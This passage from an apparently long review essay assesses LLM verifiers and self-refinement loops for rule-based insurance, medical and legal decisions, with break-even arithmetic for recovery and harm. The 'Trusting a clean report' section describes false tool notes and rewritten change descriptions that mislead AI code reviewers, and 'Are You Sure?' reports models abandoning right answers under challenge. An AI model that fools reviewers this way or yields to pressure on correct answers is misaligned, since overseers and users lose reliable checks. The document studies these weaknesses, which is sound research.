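The study also compared three ways of checking, in which a model judged a whole solution at once, gave a yes or no for each step, or reasoned at length about each step. The more finely it checked, the more often it reported mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgment is another chance of a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. To pass 90% of them, it could wrongly flag only about 1% of sound steps. The same arithmetic applies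 to a system that checks every condition in an insurance claim separately. Separate checks make a fault easier to find, but correct decisions with many conditions will often fail unless each check very rarely flags a condition that was handled correctly.

Samanta and colleagues found that newer models locate mistakes better when they write their reasoning one complete step at a time instead of as continuous text. When told that the final answer was wrong, the models pointed to the first mistake or an earlier step in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for continuous text. This measure counts pointing too early as a success, but the larger models' choices clustered around the right step, so they weren't simply picking early steps. Three other models labeled the first mistakes, and all three named the same step only 51% of the time, so these labels are less reliable than Tyen and colleagues'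 human labels.

A rule-based system that writes a separate entry for each condition may get the same benefit. But these models were told that an error existed. In use, a verifier must first determine whether there is an error, and the recall and specificity above show that models do this unreliably for their own answers.

### Blindness to one's own errors

A model may overlook a mistake because it wrote the mistake itself. Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in models' own output and in text attributed to someone else. He called the difference in how often models corrected them the self-correction blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) reports that Tsui found an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that appending the word "Wait" to the output reduced this rate by 89.3%.

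Tsui measured whether models corrected the error, which requires both detecting and repairing it, but the errors were identical in both places, so an inability to repair them can't explain the difference. The effect of "Wait" also suggests that the models could often recognise the error but carried on writing. These results are the best argument for running a check in a fresh context, where the draft is presented as somebody else's text. They don't show that a fresh context produces a good verifier, because the comparison didn't measure recall or specificity on ordinary drafts, and a prompt that makes a model doubt its wrong answers may also make it doubt its right ones.

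Petrova and Vejsiu propose a mathematical explanation. They use the spectral radius, ρ, to describe whether a small disturbance inside the model grows or fades as the model writes, and claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a cue such as "Wait" works only if its strength κ exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But in their proof of this second claim, they derive the opposite condition, that κ must be below the threshold. The stated claim is also odd, because the threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so any cue would remove the blind spot wherever it exists. Tsui's observation doesn't depend on this theory, but it remains unexplained.

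### Checking each step against the sources

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested a verifier that checks a model's reasoning as the model writes it. The questions require facts from several passages, for example whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model writes one small fact at a time, such as "Lake Eden is in Alberta", and the verifier compares it with the passages before the next step. If the passages don't support the fact, the verifier returns a diagnosis and guidance for correcting it.

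In the lakes example, the model placed Lake Eden in New York because another passage described a community called Eden there. When asked to check this step, the model approved it. The separate verifier found the passage about Lake Eden, which is in Alberta.

Five models answered 3,000 questions in three ways.

| Method | Average accuracy of final answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No verification | 76.7 |
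| The model checks its own steps | 75.2 |
| A separate trained verifier checks them | 85.6 |

Self-checking lowered accuracy for four of the five models and raised it for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest without verification. SAFE's verifier, a separate model, raised it for all five. Both kinds of check had access to the passages, so access to the evidence alone doesn't explain the difference. SAFE's verifier had also trained on 11,500 examples built from the same three question sets. The comparison doesn't show whether this training or the use of a separate model mattered more, so an untrained second model might do no better than the self-check.

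These figures are for final accuracy, which rose partly because the verifier steered the generator. Kwon and colleagues don't report how many bad steps the verifier caught or how many good ones it rejected. In a further test of three models, average accuracy was 75.0% without verification, 81.4% when the verifier only diagnosed the error, and 86.0% when it also gave guidance on what to do next. The diagnosis accounted for a little over half of the gain and the guidance for the rest, though in giving guidance the verifier may have been solving part of the problem itself.

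Kwon and colleagues also trained a version of the verifier to notice missing evidence. They removed one necessary passage from each of 300 test cases and let the verifier write a search query. Accuracy was 85.8% with the passages that the search returned and 44.9% without them. This is promising for systems that fail to retrieve a clause, but a rule-based system faces a harder test. When a question needs a chain of facts, a missing passage leaves a visible gap in the chain. Trace A has no such gap, because the deadline and the filing date are enough to reach a refusal, and neither mentions a waiver. Every test case also lacked a passage, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier would make a system search for evidence it already had.

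### Checking against a list of obligations

A verifier needs a list of what should be present to detect that something is missing. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) provides such a list, called a disease profile, for each respiratory disease. Language models extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the results. Each profile includes the disease's typical findings, evidence against it, similar diseases to rule out, necessary tests, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis.

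When a model suggests pulmonary embolism, the verifier looks up the profile for that diagnosis and marks each of its obligations as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A test that nobody has run counts as unresolved, not as a negative result. The verifier can then make limited changes, such as adding a missing test, restoring an alternative diagnosis or postponing the final decision.

An insurer could build similar profiles for reasons to refuse a claim. The profile for "Refused as late" would require a check for a written excuse, and that item would be unresolved in Trace A. The verifier would then have information it couldn't get by rereading the trace. But this works only if the profile includes the exception, and De Jure's section-by-section records might omit it.

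Cao and Chen scored the revised answers from 0 to 1 on 188 difficult cases, each with evidence presented in three stages. For GPT-5.5, removing the profiles lowered the precision of the final diagnosis from 0.71 to 0.62 and the score for planning tests from 0.64 to 0.33. Profiles written by specialists scored at most 0.03 higher than the extracted ones.

None of these scores measures how well the verifier detects errors. The score for planning tests is particularly hard to interpret because it rewards answers that recommend the necessary tests, and the profiles list such tests. A system could therefore gain points by copying from the list without identifying which drafts were deficient. A language model also checks which obligations the draft has met, and it may mark an obligation as satisfied when the draft only mentions it.

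### A reviewer that can delay the decision

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, combine a reviewer in a separate context with an exact quote check. Their test uses 1,050 cases from medical journals and shows the model each patient's findings one at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or commits to one of ten diagnoses. Three models marked the point where the evidence first ruled out every alternative, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. The researchers also tested one of those three models, Claude Opus 4.8.

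When the diagnosing model proposes an answer, the reviewer receives the same evidence and reference material on easily confused diseases. It returns a verdict, either to accept the diagnosis or to wait, and quotes the findings that support that verdict. A program then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record. The system submits a diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it and the quotations match.

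The researchers tested 200 cases with and without the reviewer. All figures below are percentages of those cases, with the result without the reviewer given first.

| Model | Correct | Diagnosed too early | Never diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.0 → 75.5 | 19.5 → 15.0 | 0.5 → 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 → 68.5 | 24.0 → 18.0 | 0.0 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.5 → 63.0 | 23.0 → 14.5 | 0.0 → 6.0 |
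| Kimi-K2.6 | 74.0 → 78.0 | 27.0 → 20.5 | 0.5 → 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5 → 86.5 | 18.0 → 15.0 | 1.0 → 8.5 |

Accuracy rose for every model, although a gain of 3.5 percentage points on 200 cases is only seven patients. The reviewer also left more patients without any diagnosis, as we would expect if it sometimes rejected good drafts.

Like SAFE and VeriDx, this test measures outcomes, not the reviewer's recall or specificity. It is also hard to infer from the outcomes how well the reviewer detects bad diagnoses, because a rejected case is diagnosed again with more evidence. Even a reviewer that rejected diagnoses at random would delay some of them, and delay improves accuracy. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues blocked every early diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient, without judging whether the diagnosis was right. Accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage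 points. A comparison with random delays would show how much of the reviewer's benefit came from recognising bad diagnoses.

Removing the reference material lowered scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 9.0 for removing the reviewer, which again suggests that new information helps more than a second opinion. Neither component accounts for much of the whole system's largest reported gain, 51.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. On its own, Opus never gave a diagnosis in 59.8% of cases. With both components removed, Opus still scored 75.0% on the 200 cases using the rest of the system, compared with 34.2% for the model alone on the full set.

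That ablation didn't measure the effect of the quote check on its own. Even with the check, a reviewer can quote a real finding in support of the wrong disease.

### Trusting a clean report

A verifier often receives other information along with the draft, such as a note from an earlier check saying that a program found no missing conditions. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when such a note is false. They had models audit pairs of functions for security flaws, where one version contained a real flaw and the other had the repair. This tests error detection directly, because finding the flawed version corresponds to recall and clearing the repaired one corresponds to specificity.

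The researchers attached notes that looked like the output of a code-analysis program. Some notes were true. In others, the researchers falsely stated that the flawed version contained a safety check or that the repaired version lacked one. The models could have refuted every false note by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes, but 64% when given a false all-clear about the same lines of code. Of seven models tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 points. In the example of 1,000 drafts, a fall in recall from 75% to 64% would let 36 wrong decisions through instead of 25.

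False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. With them, deepseek-chat cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67%. Liu and Gao explain that a false alarm directs the model to the line in question, where it finds the supposedly missing check, whereas a false all-clear gives it no reason to look. Models that already called most functions flawed were harder to mislead, but only because they were poor at clearing sound code. Across the seven later models, a false all-clear moved verdicts towards its claim by 16 percentage points more than a false alarm did.

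A trace that supports a decision consists largely of statements that a condition is satisfied or an exception does not apply. If the finding carries over from code to rules, a line such as "Clause 3 checked, no written excuse on file" could stop a verifier from opening the insurer's letter. The notes in this experiment were short technical claims, not persuasive arguments for a decision. Liu and Gao cite studies of text closer to such arguments, but the results conflict. In one, Alexopoulos and colleagues rewrote the descriptions that accompany code changes until they had hidden 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers. In another, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a set of 100 samples.

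Telling the verifier to be sceptical isn't a dependable remedy. The most promising instruction, to treat the notes as claims that need checking, raised accuracy under false all-clears by 18 points on the first set of functions but failed on a second. A better method was to check each note against the code in a separate call, then show the auditing model which notes were false. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false all-clears by 12 points without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. For a rule-based system, the equivalent would be to give the verifier the claim "no written excuse on file" and the case documents, and have it look for the letter before it sees the rest of the argument.

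## When does refinement repair an answer, and when does it spoil one?

When a verifier flags a draft, the system can rewrite it or send it to a person. A rewrite can correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one, and the system usually can't detect which has happened. Whether rewriting helps overall depends on the verifier, the rewriter, and how many of the drafts were right to begin with.

### The loop and its break-even point

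A refinement loop has five steps:

1. Draft: the model reads the case and the retrieved rules and writes a first answer, y₀.
2. Findings: a verifier examines the current answer, yₜ, and lists any faults.
3. Revision: the model receives the case, the rules, yₜ and the findings, and writes a new answer, y′.
4. Acceptance: a rule determines whether y′ replaces yₜ. The simplest rule always accepts the new answer. A stricter one keeps the old answer unless the model names a concrete mistake in it.
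5. Stopping: the loop returns to step 2 until the verifier finds no fault or the loop has run a set number of rounds. The system then releases the answer or hands the case over.

Let a be the accuracy of the first drafts, R the recovery rate and H the harm rate. A share 1 − a of the drafts is wrong, and the loop repairs R of those. A share a is right, and the loop spoils H of those. Therefore

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

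The change is zero when a = R / (R + H). Below that accuracy the loop gains, and above it the loop loses.

If the verifier has 70% recall and 90% specificity, as in the previous section, and the rewriter repairs half of the wrong drafts it receives and spoils half of the right ones, then R is 0.70 × 0.5 = 35% and H is 0.10 × 0.5 = 5%. The loop therefore breaks even at a draft accuracy of 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts.

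| Initial accuracy | Drafts flagged | Right before rewriting | Right after rewriting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 340 | 60 | 170 | +11 points |
| 87.5% | 175 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 160 | 90 | 80 | −1 point |

After rewriting, half of the flagged drafts are always right. Rewriting therefore improves accuracy when 60% of first drafts are right, because most flagged drafts were wrong, but reduces it at 90%, because more than half of them were already right. A developer could see the same system gain accuracy on a hard test set and lose it in an office with easier cases.

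More rounds don't remove the limit. If R and H stay the same, each round in this example moves accuracy 40% of the remaining distance to the break-even point. An initial accuracy of 60% rises to 71% and then 77.6%, while 90% falls to 89% and then 88.4%. Real loops may do worse, because the easiest errors tend to be fixed first, and Samanta and colleagues found that specificity fell sharply in later rounds.

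The same formula applies to support or completeness, each with its own recovery and harm rates, so a loop can improve one while worsening the other. For example, if the verifier flags a groundwater finding for citing the wrong document, the rewriter may delete the finding. The answer then contains no unsupported claim, but it also gives no ground for the refusal.

### Sending flagged drafts to a person

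Suppose the insurer whose drafts are 90% right sends the 160 flagged ones to a claims handler and releases the other 840, of which 810 are right. To improve on the original drafts, the handler has to decide more than 90 of the 160 (56%) correctly. The rewriter gets only 80 right. A handler who decides 90% of them correctly would bring the total to 954 right decisions out of 1,000, compared with 900 for the drafts alone and 890 after automatic rewriting.

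The verifier is the same in both cases, but a handler who opens the file and finds that the draft was right can let it stand. A false alarm then takes up time without spoiling a correct decision. The handler can also get information the system doesn't have, for instance by calling the surveyor. This works only if the handler decides the case rather than assuming that a flagged draft is wrong. The 30 wrong drafts that the verifier passed still go out.

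### Twenty-nine models reconsider their answers

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured recovery and harm for 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer with no new evidence, a process called intrinsic self-correction. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim).

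Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where a setting is one model on one question set. The formula helps explain the poor results on BoolQ, since all but one of the models started above 80% there and had few errors to repair. Twelve of the 20 falls on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point, so the second pass usually just wasted computation, but it occasionally caused a large loss. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, though some losses may be formatting failures, because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

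The table gives the recovery and harm rates for four settings. The last column applies the break-even formula to Zhang's counts. All figures except the change are percentages.

| Model and question set | Initial accuracy | Recovery | Harm | Change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 | 87 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 94 |
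| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 | 92 |

Llama-3.1-70B's results were close to those in the invented insurer example. It repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired a smaller share of its errors but still ended with more right answers than it started with, because it rarely changed answers that were already right.

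Refinement can raise a model's accuracy substantially even when it spoils many correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 it had got right. With the same repair and spoilage rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points.

Llama's starting score of 17.4% is also suspiciously low. Zhang doesn't explain it, and even the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9% on the same problems. The documented settings for one GSM8K run of another model limited each answer to 256 tokens. If Llama had a similar limit, some of its "repairs" may have been calculations it hadn't had room to finish the first time.

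Some gains on Corr2Cause may also be misleading. Three models started at exactly 84.77%, probably because they gave the same answer to every question and that answer is usually right. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on revision, but it could have done so largely by giving that common answer more often, without reasoning any better.

### How the instruction and the acceptance rule matter

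Zhang also gave eleven models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. One was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction, which told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered accuracy the least. Stronger encouragement to switch repaired more answers but spoiled even more. A verifier that reports its findings too forcefully might have a similar effect on a rewriter, although the models in this experiment received no verifier findings.

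A strict acceptance rule can keep refinement from spoiling right answers by blocking almost all changes, including repairs. In one GSM8K run, OLMo-3-7B had to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete error. The same 533 answers were right before and after the second pass, so the pass neither repaired nor spoiled any.

A more ambitious method is to predict which answers revision will improve. Zhang trained a "gate", a small program that uses signs such as the model's confidence and the format of its first answer to determine whether to ask for a revision. The results were mixed.

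| Model and question set | First answer | Always revise | Revise when the gate says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the gain came from revising, so comparing the gated results only with the first answers would overstate the gate's effect. In the last two rows, the gate blocked useful revisions. Zhang then recorded a choice for each setting to keep the first answer, always revise, or use the gate. Accuracy still fell below that of the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

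These gate results are exploratory. Zhang could not confirm for every setting that the data used to build the gate were separate from the data used to test it, and any overlap would make the gates look better than they are. Only two settings had full records for checking the before-and-after counts, and prompts and length limits differed between models. The study also excludes commercial frontier models.

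Finally, in the experiments, a spoiled answer counts as much as a repaired one. Zhang's formula for the value of revising allows a different weight, λ, for harm, which would move the break-even point to R / (R + λH). An insurer might consider spoiling a right decision twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, perhaps because the file would then record the error as a correction. With that weight, the loop in the first example would break even at 78% instead of 87.5%.

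### Are stronger models worse at repairing their errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that better models have lower recovery rates and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li asked each to check and correct the solutions it had got wrong. The last column below, calculated from these counts, shows the harm rate at which spoiled answers would cancel out the repairs.

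| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | Repaired (%, with 95% interval) | Harm rate that cancels the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 16.7 (6–35) | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4 | 168 | 26.8 (20–34) | 13.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 29.1 (22–37) | 12.2 |

Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were slips in calculation, whereas 77% of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. Deeper errors are plausibly harder to repair by refinement, since redoing a sum can expose a slip but not a habitual misreading. That would be a problem for rule-based decisions, where misreading an exception is more worrying than a slip in calculation.

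However, the evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek had only 30 errors to repair and repaired 5, and the interval for its repair rate overlaps both of the others. The models also labelled their own errors by type, and nobody checked the labels.

The last column matters even if the paradox is due to chance. Spoiling five of DeepSeek's 470 right answers would have cancelled its gain. Even with Claude 3 Haiku's higher recovery rate, spoiling about nine would have been enough. Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so we don't know how many right ones each model would have spoiled.

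Up to three rounds of reflection raised GPT-3.5's recovery rate to 67.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's to 60.8%, but again there were no right answers for reflection to spoil. Li also says that giving models the error locations they had identified themselves "hurts all models", but the reported figures show this for only two of them. DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. Because the models chose these locations themselves, the result doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who found that models corrected more errors when given the true location.

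### The early claims and the answer key

Interest in such loops grew in 2023. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own output and revises it, several times if necessary. Madaan and colleagues reported that this improved outputs on several tasks. In Chain-of-Verification, the model plans questions that would test its draft, answers them and then revises the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues claimed that this reduced hallucination, meaning invented content.

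Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, challenged this line of work on three grounds. First, they found that some of the reported gains in reasoning depended on an answer key. Earlier researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of correction with and without the key and measured the percentage of right answers.

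| Model and question set | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

An answer key sets H to zero in the break-even formula, so accuracy can't fall, but the key can also give away part of the answer. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among those not yet ruled out would repair half of its errors in two tries, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 repaired.

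Huang and colleagues also argued that because a loop calls the model several times, a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number of calls. They tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to GSM8K problems against self-consistency, which takes the majority answer from independent attempts. With six responses each, the debate scored 83.2% and self-consistency 85.3%. With nine, the scores were 83.0% and 88.2%. The debate did improve on a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but by less than self-consistency did with the same number of responses.

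Refinement can seem to improve an answer when the revision prompt contains instructions that the first prompt should have included. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%, but their first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use them all. With a prompt that did, Huang and colleagues got 81.8% on the first attempt, and refinement lowered it to 75.1%. Refinement could seem to help a rule-based system for the same reason if its first prompt asked for a decision and the instruction to check for exceptions appeared only in the verifier's prompt.

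Huang and colleagues' results concern reasoning rather than invented facts, and they didn't test Chain-of-Verification. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) criticizes that method more directly, arguing that a model that answers its own verification questions from memory can't supply knowledge it lacks.

Another experiment shows that models have some ability to detect their own errors. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged every answer that ten models gave to classification questions, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. Yet every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its initial accuracy was 88.4%, so even if every changed wrong answer had become right, it would have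 gained about 3.5 points and lost 9.2. Among the seven tasks, a legal one had the largest average fall, 30 points.

The word "cannot" in Huang and colleagues' title now looks too strong, since accuracy held steady or rose in 43 of Zhang's 82 settings. Their narrower warning, that nobody can assume a second pass will help a given model on a given task, has held up better. Self-checking lowered accuracy for four of the five models in the SAFE experiment. Neither Zhang nor Li tested the leading closed models of 2026, which may revise more carefully. Those models also tend to start from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for harm.

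### Loops built for medicine and law

Systems for medicine and law usually give the verifier retrieved documents, so they aren't limited to the model's own knowledge. To show that the loop helps, their developers would need to compare the full system with one that has the same documents and a similar amount of computation but doesn't verify or refine.

VeReaFine answers open-ended clinical questions. A search returns ten passages, and a verifier model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) keeps the relevant ones. If they aren't enough, the verifier writes a new query, up to three times. A 7-billion-parameter model then drafts an answer from the selected passages. The verifier labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and the drafting model rewrites or removes the unsupported ones.

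Phasook and colleagues compared VeReaFine with the drafting model alone on 500 expert-written questions. One measure was how much of the reference answer a response covered, taken at the 75th percentile of responses. With VeReaFine, this score rose from 0.168 to 0.269 for short answers and from 0.358 to 0.559 for explanations of why a given answer was wrong. The drafting model alone had no retrieved passages, second model or extra rounds, so any of these could have produced the gain. They entered VeReaFine in a contest that allowed only three submissions, and they leave a comparison with retrieval alone to future work.

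They also argue that no round of refinement can lower factuality if the verifier has "non-negative correction fidelity". This condition seems to assume that the verifier's corrections do no net harm, which an experiment would need to establish.

In *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026), a search and a reranking program select five research abstracts, and Llama-3-8B writes an answer with a rationale that cites them. GPT-4o then assigns each statement in the rationale to one of eight categories, such as explicitly supported, inferred from context or contradicted. The system returns these labels with the answer but never uses them to change it, so verification can't have improved accuracy.

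In the published ablation, three additions to ordinary retrieval raised accuracy on yes-or-no biomedical questions from BioASQ. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.8% when the model also wrote a rationale, to 87.4% with reranking and to 89.1% with examples chosen to resemble each question. On PubMedQA, the rationale raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.0%, or 15 more correct answers out of 500, and the later additions lowered it slightly. The baseline used less computation because it included no rationale. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests.

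The labels could still help a reader find a badly supported claim, but the summary score built from them is generous. It counts a statement as supported if it falls into any of four "correct" categories, one of which covers correct conclusions whose cited documents don't support them. Khan and colleagues compared the verifier with two human annotators on only four examples. The verifier's average score was 0.94, against 0.85 and 0.65 for the annotators.

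*Self-MedRAG* (2026) comes closer to isolating the loop's effect. It reports that adding a module that repeatedly checks the rationale against evidence raised accuracy from 69.1% to 79.8% on PubMedQA and from 80.0% to 83.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Repeated checking also takes extra computation, so these gains alone don't show that it beats using the same computation for a vote among several answers.

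### A legal loop with a better comparison

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes both an ablation and a comparison with repeated sampling. The system predicts whether a court supported or rejected a claim. A version of Llama-3.1-70B, further trained on Hong Kong cases, identifies the points in dispute, then reasons through them one step at a time. A second trained model scores each step on whether it is correct, advances the argument and is likely to lead to the right judgment. The system treats a step as faulty if any of the three scores is below 0.5.

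The system then classifies the fault as one of eight types and applies a matching remedy. It retrieves statutes and earlier cases for a misapplied legal principle, traces the step back to the case file for a conclusion that conflicts with the facts, and runs a calculation in Python for a wrong amount of compensation.

In one example, a woman had slipped in a Hong Kong railway station. The model first applied strict liability, under which the operator would be liable even without fault. The system then retrieved the relevant ordinance, which requires only reasonable care, and in the revised reasoning her claim failed because the operator had regularly inspected and cleaned the station.

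The table gives the percentage of cases in which each version agreed with the court.

| Version | Hong Kong cases | Chinese criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without verification or correction | 74.49 | 71.00 |
| Ten full attempts, with a trained legal verifier choosing one | 76.82 | 74.55 |
| Correction, with an untrained model as verifier | 78.12 | 74.31 |
| Full system | 80.27 | 76.95 |

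Removing verification and correction lowered the score on the Hong Kong cases by 5.78 points. The full system also beat the best of the ten-attempt methods, and Shi and colleagues say it used less computation. They estimate that a case with one correction takes roughly 4,500 output tokens, most of them for finding the right statute, while ten attempts at the reasoning alone would take 8,000 to 10,000.

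This is the best evidence here that a loop can improve decisions under rules, but it doesn't show that rereading the draft caused the improvement. The correction step brings in statutes and cases, while the ten-attempt methods, as described, only choose among finished answers. Of the eight remedies, removing the one for misapplied legal principles lowered accuracy the most, from 80.27% to 77.15%. With an untrained verifier, the loop kept more than half of its gain, which also suggests that much of the benefit came from the steps taken after an error was flagged. A fairer test would retrieve the same legal sources for every case before the first draft.

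The task is also easier than a real one. To make sure the case facts were sufficient, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 add facts from the court's reasoning. GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for details that gave away the result, but the descriptions still indicate which facts the judge found important. This probably raises every version's score, so it is more reason to doubt the 80% than the difference between the rows. Shi and colleagues don't report how many right judgments the loop spoiled, so we can't calculate a break-even point for courts with easier or harder cases.

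### What a strong checker changes

Refinement loops work much better when the checker rarely raises a false alarm. Programming is the clearest case. Huang and colleagues point to work in which models fixed their code after seeing the results of running it. If the task comes with unit tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with the required output, a failed test is strong evidence of a fault, and the error message helps locate it. The loop can stop once the tests pass and leave working code unchanged.

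The break-even formula shows why false alarms matter so much. We can apply it to the earlier verifier, with 70% recall and 90% specificity, and the same rewriter, which repairs half the wrong answers it receives and spoils half the right ones.

| Verifier | Recovery | Harm | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% recall, 90% specificity | 35% | 5% | 87.5% |
| 100% recall, 90% specificity | 50% | 5% | 90.9% |
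| 70% recall, 99% specificity | 35% | 0.5% | 98.6% |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% lets the loop help a system that is already right 98% of the time, whereas catching every wrong draft barely moves the break-even point. Unit tests can miss errors that they don't cover, but if the tests are sound, they won't raise false alarms by failing correct code.

Parts of a rule-based decision allow an equally strong check, such as counting days against a limit or searching the policy for a quotation. A loop that rewrites only when such a check fails would seldom change a sound draft. But no such check can settle whether the insurer's letter excuses the delay in the cellar claim, so a loop that revises that judgment still depends on a fallible reader.

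## What changes when a program applies the rules?

A program that can count days against a limit could also apply the rest of the policy, if somebody has written its clauses as rules the program can run. A language model then reads the file and records the facts, a rule executor derives the decision from them, and the model writes up the result. The executor checks every case against every exception in its rules, but it cannot detect that a rule or a fact is wrong.

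### Running the cellar claim

The three clauses of the cellar policy fit into one formula, the one that illustrated VERDICT earlier:

pay = covered AND (on time OR excused)

The model reads the facts, and the program derives the conditions.

| What the model reads in the file | What the program derives |
|---|---|
| The claim arrived on day 45 | on time = (45 ≤ 30) = false |
| The insurer excused the delay in writing | excused = true |
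| Groundwater came through the floor and the pipes were intact | covered = false |

So pay = false AND (false OR true), which is false, and the program refuses the claim. The model then writes the letter to the claimant. If nothing restricts what it writes, it could still wrongly give the missed deadline as the reason, so the wording needs a check even when the decision doesn't.

The idea is older than language models. *Confidently Wrong* recounts that in 1986 Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published an encoding of the British Nationality Act 1981 in the programming language Prolog. They wrote the rules by hand. A language model can now draft such rules from the text of a statute and extract the facts from a file. This saves labour, but either step can introduce errors.

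Designers also have to choose what the program does when a fact is missing, for example when the surveyor's report is lost and nobody knows whether the policy covers the damage.

| How the program treats the missing fact | Result |
|---|---|
| It counts anything it can't prove as false, as the 1986 encoding did | Refuse |
| It pays if payment is consistent with the known facts | Pay |
| It tests whether payment and refusal are each consistent with the known facts, and decides only if one of them isn't | Insufficient evidence |

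Each of the three programs is consistent, but they give three different answers to the same claim. If the policy doesn't specify which treatment is right, the programmer has in effect added a rule to it.

### A program that follows clinical guidelines

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labour with a system called MedDEx. A language model turns a patient's record into values for a fixed list of conditions. A program uses those values to follow the guideline's decision tree to the permitted recommendations, and the model writes an answer from that part of the guideline. Two coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the rule code. The researchers checked the code against the guidelines but say this does not replace independent clinical validation.

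The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 patient cases, each with the guideline that applies, and the model must give a conclusion and the path that leads to it. All scores are out of 100.

| Method | MedGUIDE accuracy | MEGA-CDP conclusion | MEGA-CDP path |
|---|---|---|---|
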